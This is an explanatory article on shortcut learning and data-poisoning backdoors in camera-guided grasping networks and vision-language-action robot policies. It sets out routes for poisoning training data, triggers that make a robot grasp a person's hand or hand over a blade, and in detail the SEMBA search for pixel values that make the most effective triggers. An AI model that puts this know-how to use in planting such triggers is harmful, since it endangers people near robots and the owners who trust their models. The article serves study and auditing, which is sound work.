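# Shortcut features and backdoor triggers in vision models for robotic grasping

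## How does a camera-guided robot choose what to grasp, and what is a backdoor?

A vision-guided robot uses camera images to decide where its gripper should close on an object. Many current systems make this decision with a neural network trained on images in which people or simulators have marked good grasps. The main advantage of such a network is that it can handle objects nobody modelled in advance. However, it also learns whatever regularities the training images contain, including some unrelated to grasping. If a patch of a certain colour or depth coincides with good grasps in the training data, the network may give that patch a high score wherever it appears, and the robot will reach for it.

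A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Related failures can arise without an attacker when a model learns a shortcut, an easily learned feature that lowers training error without capturing what the task requires. Both problems affect the same few steps between the camera and the gripper.

### From image to gripper

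The usual setting is an arm with two parallel jaws that reaches down from above. Li (2026), in *Safe AI-Powered Visual Grasping for Human-Robot Interaction*, describes this as 4-DOF (four degrees of freedom) grasping, in which the gripper moves along three axes and turns only about the vertical one. The camera supplies an RGB-D image, which has three colour channels and a fourth for distance from the camera. The distance channel often has gaps, called depth holes. Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*, found that their camera returned no valid distance for many black or reflective objects, and their software filled these holes with estimates before passing the image to the network.

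Researchers describe a grasp as a rectangle on the image, using five numbers (x, y, w, h, θ). The point (x, y) is the centre of the rectangle, w is how far the jaws open, h is the size of the jaws, and θ is the rectangle's angle to the horizontal axis of the image. On a real robot, the gripper's construction fixes h and limits w (Depierre, Dellandréa and Chen, 2018, *Jacquard*). A flat rectangle is enough to describe a three-dimensional movement because the depth channel supplies the height.

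Older systems sampled many candidate rectangles and ranked them one at a time, which could take from a second to tens of seconds. Morrison and colleagues replaced this with a small convolutional network, GG-CNN, that proposes a grasp at every pixel in one pass. It has 62,420 parameters and took 6 milliseconds per depth image on a desktop computer. *Skeleton-Guided Geometry-Aware Auto-Labeling for Robotic Grasping* (2026) still calls GG-CNN a common architecture.

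A network of this kind outputs three maps, each the size of the input image:

- The grasp quality map gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how good a grasp centred there would be.
- The width map gives the jaw opening to use at that pixel.
- The angle map gives the rotation to use at that pixel.

Rotating a two-jawed gripper by 180° gives the same grasp, so angles of 89° and −89° describe nearly identical grasps even though the numbers are far apart. GG-CNN therefore outputs the sine and cosine of twice the angle. Doubling gives 178° and −178°, which are only 4° apart on the circle, and the formula θ = ½ arctan(sin 2θ / cos 2θ) recovers the original angle.

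To choose a grasp, the software smooths the quality map slightly, finds the pixel with the highest score, and reads the width and angle from the same position in the other two maps. *Evaluating Gaussian Grasp Maps for Generative Grasping Models* (2022) builds its grasp rectangles the same way. When the system needs several candidates, it takes local peaks of the quality map and grasps them in order from highest to lowest.

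What remains is geometry. Li, Gao and Chong (2025), in *Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping*, set out the conversion. Suppose the chosen pixel is (x, y), the measured depth there is d, the image centre is (a, b), and the camera's focal lengths in pixels are f and g. The point's position relative to the camera is then

X = (x − a) · d / f,  Y = (y − b) · d / g,  Z = d.

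For instance, if the focal length is 600 pixels, a point that appears 60 columns right of the image centre at a depth of half a metre is 5 centimetres to the right of the camera's axis. A second transformation, measured beforehand by hand-eye calibration, converts camera coordinates into coordinates relative to the robot's base. The controller then works out the joint angles that bring the gripper to that position.

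In the simpler of the two routines that Morrison and colleagues tried, the gripper moved to about 170 millimetres above the target, went straight down, closed and lifted. This routine succeeded on 110 of 120 attempts with household objects, and on 67 of 80 with 3D-printed shapes designed to be hard to grasp. A force reading could stop the descent if the gripper hit something. But once a pixel was chosen, no later step checked what lay at that point, so the arm acted on any error in the quality map.

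### Where the scores come from

GG-CNN's training images came with rectangles that people had drawn around good grasps. Morrison and colleagues turned these rectangles into targets for the quality map. Pixels in the central third of a rectangle, where the middle of the gripper would go, get the value 1, and every other pixel in the image gets 0. The pixels set to 0 include the table and the parts of the object that no gripper could hold, but also good grasps that the labeller did not draw. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its maps and these targets.

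When a network is trained with squared error, its score at a pixel is, in the ideal case, the share of similar training pixels that were labelled 1. Suppose 80 in 100 training pixels with a certain kind of surroundings are labelled 1 and the rest 0. The constant output q that minimises the average squared error, 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², is 0.8. Papers in the field usually describe the score as the probability of a successful grasp, and the two should be close if the pixels are labelled honestly and thoroughly. But the labels are the network's only information about success, so whoever supplies them determines what counts as a good grasp.

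The map has flaws even when no one has tampered with the training labels. *Skeleton-Guided Geometry-Aware Auto-Labeling for Robotic Grasping* reports that these networks often produce several separate high-scoring regions on one object, some of them near the object's border, where the predicted angle or width may be wrong.

The targets also don't identify the object. A pixel on a pen and a pixel on a knife blade both have the value 1 if each is in the middle of a marked grasp. The network is class-agnostic, meaning that it scores grasps without classifying objects. Designers want this because a robot outside the laboratory may encounter an almost unlimited range of objects, too many to define a category for each.

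Ainetter and Fraundorfer (2021), in *End-to-end Trainable Deep Neural Network for Robotic Grasp Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, trained one network both to detect grasps and to assign every pixel to an object class. Their software could then pick the best grasp whose centre lay on a pixel of a given class. In cluttered scenes, it picked a correct grasp 89.02% of the time. On images of single objects, adding the class output did not improve grasp accuracy, which was 92.69% without it and 92.59% with it. A designer who only wants a robot to pick things up therefore has little reason to add class labels, and most of the networks in the backdoor experiments don't use them.

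### The datasets and the measures

Li and colleagues ran their backdoor experiments on four public datasets. Two show one object at a time and two show clutter.

| Dataset | Contents | RGB-D images | Marked grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 240 real objects, one per image | 885 | 5,110 good, 2,909 bad |
| Jacquard | over 11,000 simulated objects, one per image | about 54,000 | 1.1 million locations |
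| OCID (grasp version) | real cluttered scenes, 31 object classes | 1,763 | over 75,000 |
| CBRGD | multi-object scenes on more than seven backgrounds | over 800 | about 80,000 |

The Cornell dataset, from 2011, was the first to have a major impact on grasp learning, according to the review *Grasp Learning* (2022). People drew its grasp rectangles by hand. Ainetter and Fraundorfer did the same for OCID, a dataset that other researchers had built to test image segmentation.

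Depierre and colleagues built the Jacquard dataset without human labellers. They dropped computer models of objects onto a virtual table, tried thousands of random grasps on each scene in a physics simulator, and kept those that lifted the object and carried it away. Each remaining grasp location has between one and five workable jaw sizes, which probably explains why Li and colleagues report 4.9 million annotations for Jacquard while Depierre and colleagues report 1.1 million locations.

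The accuracy figures in this literature depend on what counts as a correct grasp. The usual test is the rectangle metric. A predicted rectangle passes if its angle differs from a marked rectangle's by less than 30° and the area the two share is more than 25% of the area they cover together.

The rectangle metric is lenient. A rectangle still passes after sliding along its own length by almost three-fifths of that length. Depierre and colleagues show hopeless-looking predictions that pass, and sensible grasps that fail because nobody had marked them. When they trained a network on Cornell and tested it on Jacquard, it scored 54.28% by the rectangle metric and 42.76% when the simulator carried out the grasps. When Ainetter and Fraundorfer tightened the angle tolerance from 30° to 5°, the accuracy of their plain detector on Jacquard fell from 92.69% to 56.23%. A high score by this metric means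 that the network's predicted grasps are in roughly the right place.

For backdoors, Li and colleagues report three accuracies, all by the rectangle metric:

- Original accuracy comes from a model trained on clean data and tested on clean images.
- Clean accuracy comes from a model trained on poisoned data and tested on clean images.
- Attack accuracy comes from the same poisoned model, tested on images that each have a trigger added at a random position. A test image counts as a hit if the model's best grasp falls on the trigger.

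A successful backdoor keeps clean accuracy close to original accuracy and makes attack accuracy high. For one network on Cornell, clean and original accuracy were both 94.4%, and attack accuracy was 96.6%. Small differences between such figures mean little, because Li and colleagues held back only a tenth of each dataset for testing. For Cornell that is about 89 images, so a single image changes the result by more than one percentage point. They also split the data by image rather than by object, so the same object can appear in both the training and test sets, which tends to inflate all three figures.

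### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes a user who sends a network out for training, or downloads one trained by someone else, and accepts it if it scores well enough on a private set of test images. A malicious trainer wants the network to pass that test but to give an output of the trainer's choosing on any input with a secret property, called the trigger.

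They mainly used training-set poisoning, which means inserting tampered examples into the training data. In their best-known experiment, they took a network that recognises American traffic signs, added training images of stop signs with a small sticker, and labelled these as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a yellow square, the resulting network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

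A backdoored network can be pictured as two networks combined, one that does the ordinary task and another that detects the trigger and overrides the first when it appears. Gu and colleagues found signs of this inside the networks they studied. In a network that reads handwritten digits, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, three groups of units near the end of the image-processing layers became active only when the trigger was present.

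Ordinary testing misses such a backdoor because the test images contain no trigger to activate the planted behaviour. *StepTrigger* (2026), a study of backdoors in legged robots, gives the same explanation. Cruder kinds of poisoning, which aim to make a model worse in general, are easier to detect because the drop in accuracy shows up at the first check. Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to exploit errors in an honestly trained model. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose an innocent-looking trigger in advance.

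### How tampered data could reach a robot

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker broad control, including over the training procedure and the finished weights. Li and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker. They divide a grasping system into a robot, a depth camera, and a client, the workstation that runs the vision and control programs. They assume that the robot and camera are secure. The attacker has no direct access to the client's model and can only put poisoned examples into the data that the client trains on.

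They describe several ways in:

- A company may pay outsiders to mark grasps, and one of them may tamper with the images or labels.
- Some datasets grow by volunteer or crowdsourced contributions, which may include poisoned images.
- A firm may download a trained model from a vendor or a public repository, and that model may already carry a backdoor from poisoned training data.
- An employee with access to the training data may add poisoned examples from inside.

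The argument for these routes relies on an analogy with image datasets such as ImageNet and includes no example of a grasp dataset that someone has corrupted. The analogy is weaker for Jacquard, whose labels came from a simulator, than for Cornell and OCID, which depend on hand-drawn labels. Jacquard gives an outside labeller nothing to tamper with, but anyone who redistributes a copy could still alter it.

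Downloaded models are the route with the most direct experimental support. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. A counterpart trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points. This suggests that part of the backdoor survived retraining, though much weakened, but the experiment did not test grasping.

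*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) also assumes that the attacker can tamper only with training data, but it studies robots that do not use quality maps. Their policies learn whole movements from recorded demonstrations, so the attacker poisons a demonstration instead of a labelled image.

### A changed order with no misclassified object

A backdoor makes a traffic-sign network output the wrong label. A grasping network of the kind described above doesn't output labels, so the following invented example shows what goes wrong when one has a backdoor.

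Suppose a sponge, a cup and a marker pen lie on a table. The highest pixel on the sponge scores 0.7, the highest on the cup 0.8 and the highest on the pen 0.6, so the robot takes the cup, then the sponge, then the pen. If a trigger patch comes into view and the poisoned network scores it 0.95, the robot goes to the patch first, with the width and angle that its other two maps give for that spot, and then to the cup, sponge and pen. The scores of the three objects have not changed, and their predicted grasps could all still pass if someone compared them with marked rectangles.

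Whether this matters depends on where the patch is. Li and colleagues consider a trigger fixed to a tool, which makes the robot grip the tool in the wrong place and hand a person the blade. They also consider a trigger on a person's hand, which makes the robot close its jaws on the hand. Li later added a case where the trigger is an object lying next to a hand. The robot opens its jaws to take the object and strikes the fingers beside it.

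The example also shows how an attack can fail. If the patch had scored 0.75, the robot would have taken the cup first and then tried to grasp the patch. Even at 0.95, the patch would rank below an object that scored 0.97. A trigger in a grasping system therefore has to score higher than the best object in whatever scene the robot encounters, and the attacker has no object class to target.

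## Why do vision models learn shortcuts, and when does a shortcut become a trigger?

A network can learn any feature that helps it match the training labels, and the labels do not show which features the designers had in mind. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the first general account of the resulting failures. They argued that many of these failures, which researchers had studied under separate names such as dataset bias, have the same cause.

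Their simplest example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position. The training images could be sorted in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images with the same arrangement could not have shown which one the network used.

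On this account, a shortcut is a rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ from them systematically. An overfitted rule already fails on new images from the same source. Li and colleagues hold back a random tenth of the grasp images for testing. These images share the regularities of the rest, so a high score does not rule out a shortcut.

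Geirhos and colleagues also cite a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays well for hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly for new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of the disease.

The loss function, which measures the error that training reduces, contributes to shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues note that with the usual classification loss, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The squared error used for grasp quality maps should have a similar effect. Each pixel's contribution to a weight update is proportional to its remaining error, so if a coloured patch already predicts the label, the network has little error left from which to learn the object's shape.

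### How well a feature predicts, and how easily a network learns it

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. This explains little unless we can define what makes a solution easy without referring to what the network learned. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

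One study used artificial datasets in which two features predicted the label, and separately varied how reliable each feature was and how much it changed the input. The "core" feature was right 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was right at most that often, but was scaled up to change the input more. When both features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the shortcut. When the shortcut was scaled up enough, they relied more on it even though it was less reliable. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. The study measured the bias relative to the best possible classifier for the same data, so the shortcut's usefulness for predicting the label doesn't fully explain it.

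The same thing happened with images. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each helped predict the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

For a very wide network with two layers, Hermann and colleagues derived the trade-off mathematically. Let *a* be the strength with which a feature appears in the input, and let μ measure how far apart the feature's average values are for the two classes. A larger μ means higher predictivity. If the network is purely linear, its relative sensitivity to the two features does not depend on their strengths. If it uses ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

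a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong. The proof uses several approximations, so the ratio is only illustrative, but it shows how a modest advantage in strength can make up for being somewhat less reliable.

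In practice the two properties are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label rose. A feature that coincides more often with good grasps may therefore be both a better predictor of them and easier to learn.

### One altered pixel per image

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how small a shortcut can be. They wanted people to be able to publish images that nobody could usefully train on. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each class, they chose one pixel position and one colour, and set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. They left the test images unchanged.

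ResNet-18 classified 94.01% of the test images correctly when trained on the original images, but only 15.56% when trained on the altered ones. Guessing would give 10%. Its accuracy on the altered training images was close to 100%, a level it reached after only a few passes through the data, much faster than with clean images.

A network trained on clean images still classified 99.52% of the altered photographs correctly. To check what the network trained on the altered images had learned, Wu and colleagues moved the alterations from image to image, so that a picture of one class could carry the pixel of another. That network's answer matched the pixel's class 72.43% of the time, compared with 9.82%, about chance, for the network trained on clean images.

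Other designs also lost most of their accuracy:

| Network | Trained on clean images | Trained with one altered pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (small and old) | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% |
| CVT-7-4 (a vision transformer) | 87.46% | 18.21% |

Making the model larger did not help either. Six versions of one architecture, from 0.37 million to 146 million parameters, scored between 14.74% and 21.75%, with no clear trend.

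Wu and colleagues explain the result by how far the weights have to move during training. A network starts from random weights, and training tends to settle on a solution near them. When accuracy on the training images first reached 90%, the weights of the network trained on altered images had moved much less than those of a network trained on clean ones. The better solution still existed farther from the starting weights, but training stopped before reaching it.

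Availability must depend on more than size, because even a single pixel can act as a shortcut. Consistency also matters. When Wu and colleagues fixed the pixel's position for each class but varied its colour, accuracy on clean test images fell only to 46.22%. When they fixed the colour but varied the position, accuracy fell only to 85.34%. The first result also shows that ResNet-18, a convolutional network, can use position as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues had expected that such networks could not, because they apply the same filters everywhere in an image.

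The second result is more relevant to grasping. A single pixel of constant colour was a weak shortcut when its position varied, but a trigger for a grasping robot has to work wherever it appears, because an object can lie anywhere on a table. One-Pixel Shortcut shows that networks can rely on a tiny, consistent cue more than on everything else in a picture, but not that such a cue would direct a gripper towards it.

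Random changes to the training images weakened the effect. With Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, ResNet-18 recovered to 61.68%, and adding a broader set of random distortions raised this to 79.70%. Adversarial training, which exposes the network to small worst-case changes across the whole image, left ResNet-18 at 11.08%.

The experiment also differs from a backdoor attack in its effect on ordinary performance. Wu and colleagues altered every training image, so the network could reach nearly perfect training accuracy by learning only the alterations. In a backdoor attack, most training images have no trigger, so the network has to learn the ordinary task to get those right.

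### Shortcuts in robot policies

The clearest evidence from robots concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. Their training data, Open X-Embodiment, included both tasks, but in collections from different laboratories.

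Open X-Embodiment has over a million recorded episodes, but Xing and colleagues argue that its structure matters more than its size. They examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that scenes and camera angles vary far less within each one than pictures do in ordinary image datasets. The sub-datasets also differ widely from one another, and only 165 of the 182,158 distinct task descriptions occur in more than one of them. A camera angle can therefore reveal which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, and so which tasks are likely.

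They put this into a formula for two sub-datasets of equal weight. Let *u* stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and *v* for what does not, such as the viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset the two are independent. If the sub-datasets have no values of *u* or *v* in common, the normalised mutual information between them, a measure of correlation from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of *u* and *v* within the two sub-datasets, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the correlation falls to one third. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset, but this now settles a smaller part of what the robot should do.

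Shared examples break a shortcut only if there are enough of them. A second formula, in which overlap between the sub-datasets lowers the correlation further, overstates this effect because it gives zero correlation whenever both cover all the same values. Suppose both sub-datasets contain viewpoints A and B and tasks A and B, but viewpoint A and task A each appear 99% of the time in the first, and viewpoint B and task B each appear 99% of the time in the second. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task is then about 0.86.

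Xing and colleagues tested the idea on three models, using a simulated arm that had to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. In one sub-dataset, they paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions, and in another they paired a different range with a different set. They then swapped the pairings and checked whether the arm went to the bowl or to the position previously paired with the camera angle. When the data had little variety within sub-datasets or wide gaps between them, the models could fail every swapped test. More varied viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or smaller gaps between them, brought success above zero in all three models. However, when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints, one model's success on the swapped tests fell to zero.

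They repeated the test on a real arm with two cameras. The left camera recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm moving a tissue bag, and the right camera recorded 20 of it moving a snack bag. Both bags were on the table each time. After training on these demonstrations, π0, a large model already trained on many other robot recordings, often followed the camera angle and ignored the instruction. Human judges watched the videos and scored each trial from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (clear shortcut).

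| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success on crossed tests |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

These figures are rough because each condition had only ten trials, but the improvement from the third object is too large to be explained by chance alone. The new demonstrations contained neither of the original bags. They helped because camera angle no longer determined the task in the training data.

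In the experiments with the bowl and the bags, the researchers created the shortcut themselves, so they already knew what it was. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which correlations models exploit in a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment, or which of them matter most. Their evidence makes shortcuts in such datasets very likely, but a robot's owner cannot learn from it which features to avoid.

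### Removing the visual cue during training

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends only partly on the dataset. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle. When they paired one task's instruction with the other's camera angle, π0 followed the camera angle in 99% of tests. The much smaller SmolVLA never did, though it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. Replacing only the part of SmolVLA that interprets images and text made it take the shortcut. The model also took the shortcut often when the replacement was the one with the best scores on general vision and language tests.

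Blocking connections inside the models one at a time showed that the visual cue influences the planned action in the early layers. In the more robust models, later layers use the instruction to correct it.

They then tried a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, they attached a small classifier that predicts the task from the image alone, and adjusted the visual part of the model to make this classifier fail. This keeps changing the visual signal for the task, so the instruction becomes the more reliable signal. The table shows results for the widest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs.

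| Model | Followed the cue on crossed tests, before → after | Succeeded on crossed tests, before → after | Succeeded on familiar pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |

The average for π0.5 hides the difference between runs. The method worked in two of the three runs, but in the other the model still followed the cue about 90% of the time.

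On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired a green cup with a target on the right, and a purple cup and a blue towel with a target on the left. When these cues conflicted with the instruction, one version of SmolVLA followed the cues in every trial before scrubbing and the instruction in every trial afterward. These results come from only one training run per condition and twenty trials per combination.

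A simple classifier trained after scrubbing could still predict the task from the model's visual features, so scrubbing had changed what the action depended on without erasing the visual cue. The method would be hard to apply to the grasp networks described earlier, because it needs a task label for every training example and an instruction that can replace the visual cue. A class-agnostic network that outputs a quality map has neither. The experiments also covered only two tasks at a time, and none involved a planted trigger.

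### When a shortcut can redirect a gripper

A robot that uses a quality map moves to the point with the highest score, so a shortcut can act as a trigger only if it changes the order of the scores. Many shortcuts don't change the order. For example, if good grasps were more common on brown tables in the training data, a brown table might raise every score in the image by a similar amount, and the robot would still choose the same point. Camera angle, the main shortcut in the experiments on robot policies, similarly affects the whole image. A trigger for a grasp network has to be local and raise the score even without the object it normally belongs to.

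In a hypothetical example, a firm trains a grasping network on its own photographs of hand tools. Most of the tools have orange handles, and the labellers mark good grasps on the handles.

An accidental shortcut forms when the network learns to give orange regions high scores. When the firm buys tools with grey handles, the robot grips them badly or skips them. Tests on the firm's own photographs would not reveal the problem.

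A shortcut becomes a *natural trigger* when the feature appears where it doesn't belong. For example, a worker leaves a strip of orange tape on the table, and the network scores the tape above every tool, so the robot reaches for it. The learned link is the same as before, and anyone who notices the effect can use it on purpose.

One of the labellers plants a backdoor by adding a small printed mark to some of the photographs and labelling the mark as a good place to grasp. The network handles tools normally until such a mark comes into view.

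An adversarial patch comes from an outsider who has never touched the training data. The outsider studies the trained network, computes a pattern that the network happens to score highly, prints it, and puts it on the table.

The cases respond differently to retraining. If the firm trains a new network on the same photographs, it will probably learn both the orange shortcut and the backdoor tied to the planted mark. If the firm first removes the altered photographs, the backdoor should disappear, but the link with orange will stay. The adversarial patch was made for one network and may or may not work on the new one.

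Researchers have studied several kinds of attack on untampered grasping systems. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a protective patch optimised to receive a high grasp quality score. The paper reports that ordinary grasp networks tend to treat human hands, and objects next to them, as things to pick up. This need not be a shortcut. A finger is about the size and shape of many objects the gripper can hold, so even a network that has learned its task well may give it a high score.

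Other attacks lower the score of a good grasp. According to *AdvGrasp*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), Alharthi and Brandão (2024) did this in *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* by changing the brightness of a single pixel or placing a barely visible sphere in the scene. Wang, Han and colleagues object that a lower predicted score does not necessarily mean the physical grasp will fail.

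Wang and colleagues therefore attacked the object. They slightly deformed the computer models of 20 objects so that a previously successful grasp would slip. In simulation, with a two-fingered gripper, the full method raised the force needed to lift 14 of the objects and lowered it for the other six. They also printed two of the objects in original and deformed versions, each weighted to one kilogram. The gripper lifted both originals and dropped both deformed copies. This attack doesn't depend on a trigger or a particular network, and it doesn't draw the robot towards anything, so a defence that looks for planted features wouldn't detect it.

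### Is a backdoor just a deliberate shortcut?

There is a good argument that a backdoor trigger is a shortcut that someone has planted. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the sticker predicted the speed-limit label in the poisoned training images. The network learned it in the same way that the pneumonia network learned the metal token, because training doesn't depend on whether someone planted the correlation. Theorists have argued that, without assumptions about the attack, no one can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature using the training data alone. Li and colleagues base their attack on the same idea, adapting the search from One-Pixel Shortcut to find features that a grasp network will readily learn.

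Shortcuts and backdoors affect ordinary performance differently. A shortcut often replaces the intended rule, as in One-Pixel Shortcut, where the network could do almost nothing without the altered pixel. A useful backdoor must add an exception while leaving the intended rule working. A model with a shortcut passes ordinary tests because the test images contain the misleading feature, whereas a backdoored model passes because they don't contain the trigger. Someone who suspects a shortcut can look for regularities in the test images and break them, as Xing and colleagues did by crossing camera angles and tasks. This won't expose a backdoor if the trigger appears nowhere in the images available for testing.

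A backdoor can also depend on a combination of features instead of a single easy one. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language-action models that requires a visual cue, a phrase in the instruction and a particular robot state together. It never activated in the reported tests when only one or two of the three were present. A trigger can be something the camera sees or part of the robot's own state. In *When Attention Betrays* (2026), the trigger is an object placed in view of a real robot, which then makes dangerous movements such as hitting the table. In *State Backdoor* (2026), it is the arm's starting position.

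Some backdoors involve no shortcut in the robot's policy. *Robot Collapse* (2024) describes an attack that puts the backdoor in a separate vision-language module. The attacker trains this module on other data, and it interferes with the policy's input only when the trigger appears. The owner could therefore check every example used to train the policy and find nothing wrong.

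## How can a dataset be searched for features that would work as triggers?

Anyone with the training images can search them for likely triggers before training a grasp network. Researchers have published several methods, mostly to study attacks. Searching pixel statistics requires only the images, while searching for objects that often appear together requires a list of the objects in each image. A language model can suggest trigger objects from little more than the class names. The owner can use the same methods to audit the dataset for features that deserve a closer look.

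### Pixel values that stand out

Before training, software usually normalises the images. It subtracts each channel's average over the whole dataset and divides by that channel's standard deviation, so common values end up near zero and unusual ones far from it. Because of this, Li and colleagues expected a network to learn a patch most easily if its pixel values were as far as possible from the dataset's usual ones. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that change the input strongly.

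SEMBA (Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack) starts with a search over extreme values only. Each of the four channels of an RGB-D image can take its lowest or highest value, which gives 2⁴ = 16 candidates (eight colours, including black and white, each at minimum or maximum depth). The search tries every candidate at every pixel position, which makes 802,816 combinations for images of 224 × 224 pixels, the size used to train most of the researchers' networks. Each combination has to be compared with every image, so the researchers used a random sample of 5,000 images for the large Jacquard dataset.

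The score resembles the one in One-Pixel Shortcut. For a given candidate and position, let δ be the difference between the candidate and the pixel already there, ignoring signs and adding up the channels. Each image has its own δ, and

score = (mean of δ) / (variance of δ).

A candidate scores high if it is far from the values usually found at that position and this distance hardly changes from image to image.

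Suppose a pixel in a single-channel image has the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in four images, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Black differs from these values by 0.8 on average, and the variance of the four differences is 0.005, so black scores 0.8 / 0.005 = 160. White differs by only 0.2 on average, with the same variance, so it scores 0.2 / 0.005 = 40. For a less steady pixel, with the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, black still differs by 0.6 on average, but the variance is 0.075, so black scores only 0.6 / 0.075 = 8.

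The highest scores therefore tend to come from positions that change little between images, and in photographs of objects on a table those positions mostly show the table. So the search finds values that contrast with the background, but it doesn't directly compare them with the objects, which a trigger has to outrank.

Wu and colleagues apply their score to one class at a time. For CIFAR-10, eight colours and 1,024 positions give 8,192 candidates per class. Most grasp datasets aren't divided into classes, so Li and colleagues pool all the images and choose one value for the whole dataset. Because their search doesn't use the grasp labels, it can show which values a network would easily learn if someone paired them with good grasps, but not whether the data already contain such a pairing.

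Li and colleagues' printed formula differs from the one above in a way that could change the result. It sums the differences over all images before taking the absolute value, which leaves one total per channel and no variation between images. Read literally, its variance is taken across the four channels. The paper also defines "Var" elsewhere as a standard deviation. In words, Li and colleagues describe comparing each position across all the images, which fits the version above better.

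The two versions can favour different colours. Suppose a light grey pixel has the value 0.7 in all three colour channels of one image and 0.9 in all three channels of another, and ignore depth. By the version above, blue scores 180 and black about 27. When the pixel gets brighter, it moves away from pure blue in the red and green channels but towards it in the blue channel, so the changes partly cancel and the variance stays small. By the literal version, black and white score highest, because each differs from grey by the same amount in every channel. Three of the four values that the search found were black or white, so the program may have computed something closer to the printed formula. Anyone repeating the search should check this in the code.

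### The values found in four datasets

Li and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, to find the value that stands out least. They call it the "longcut".

| Dataset | Colour that stands out most | Depth that stands out most | Colour that stands out least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | Black | Maximum | White |
| Jacquard | Black | Minimum | Yellow |
| CBRGD | White | Maximum | Red |
| OCID | Blue | Minimum | Yellow |

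No combination of colour and depth was the best in more than one dataset, so an audit of one dataset is of little use for judging another. Li and colleagues list this dependence on the dataset among the limitations of their method.

The colours probably reflect the backgrounds. Black at one end and white at the other would fit objects photographed on a light surface, as in Cornell. Blue and yellow are exact opposites in these three channels, so the OCID result suggests warm-coloured surroundings, such as wood. CBRGD is harder to interpret because it has more than seven backgrounds, and one average may not represent any of them well. An auditor could search each background separately.

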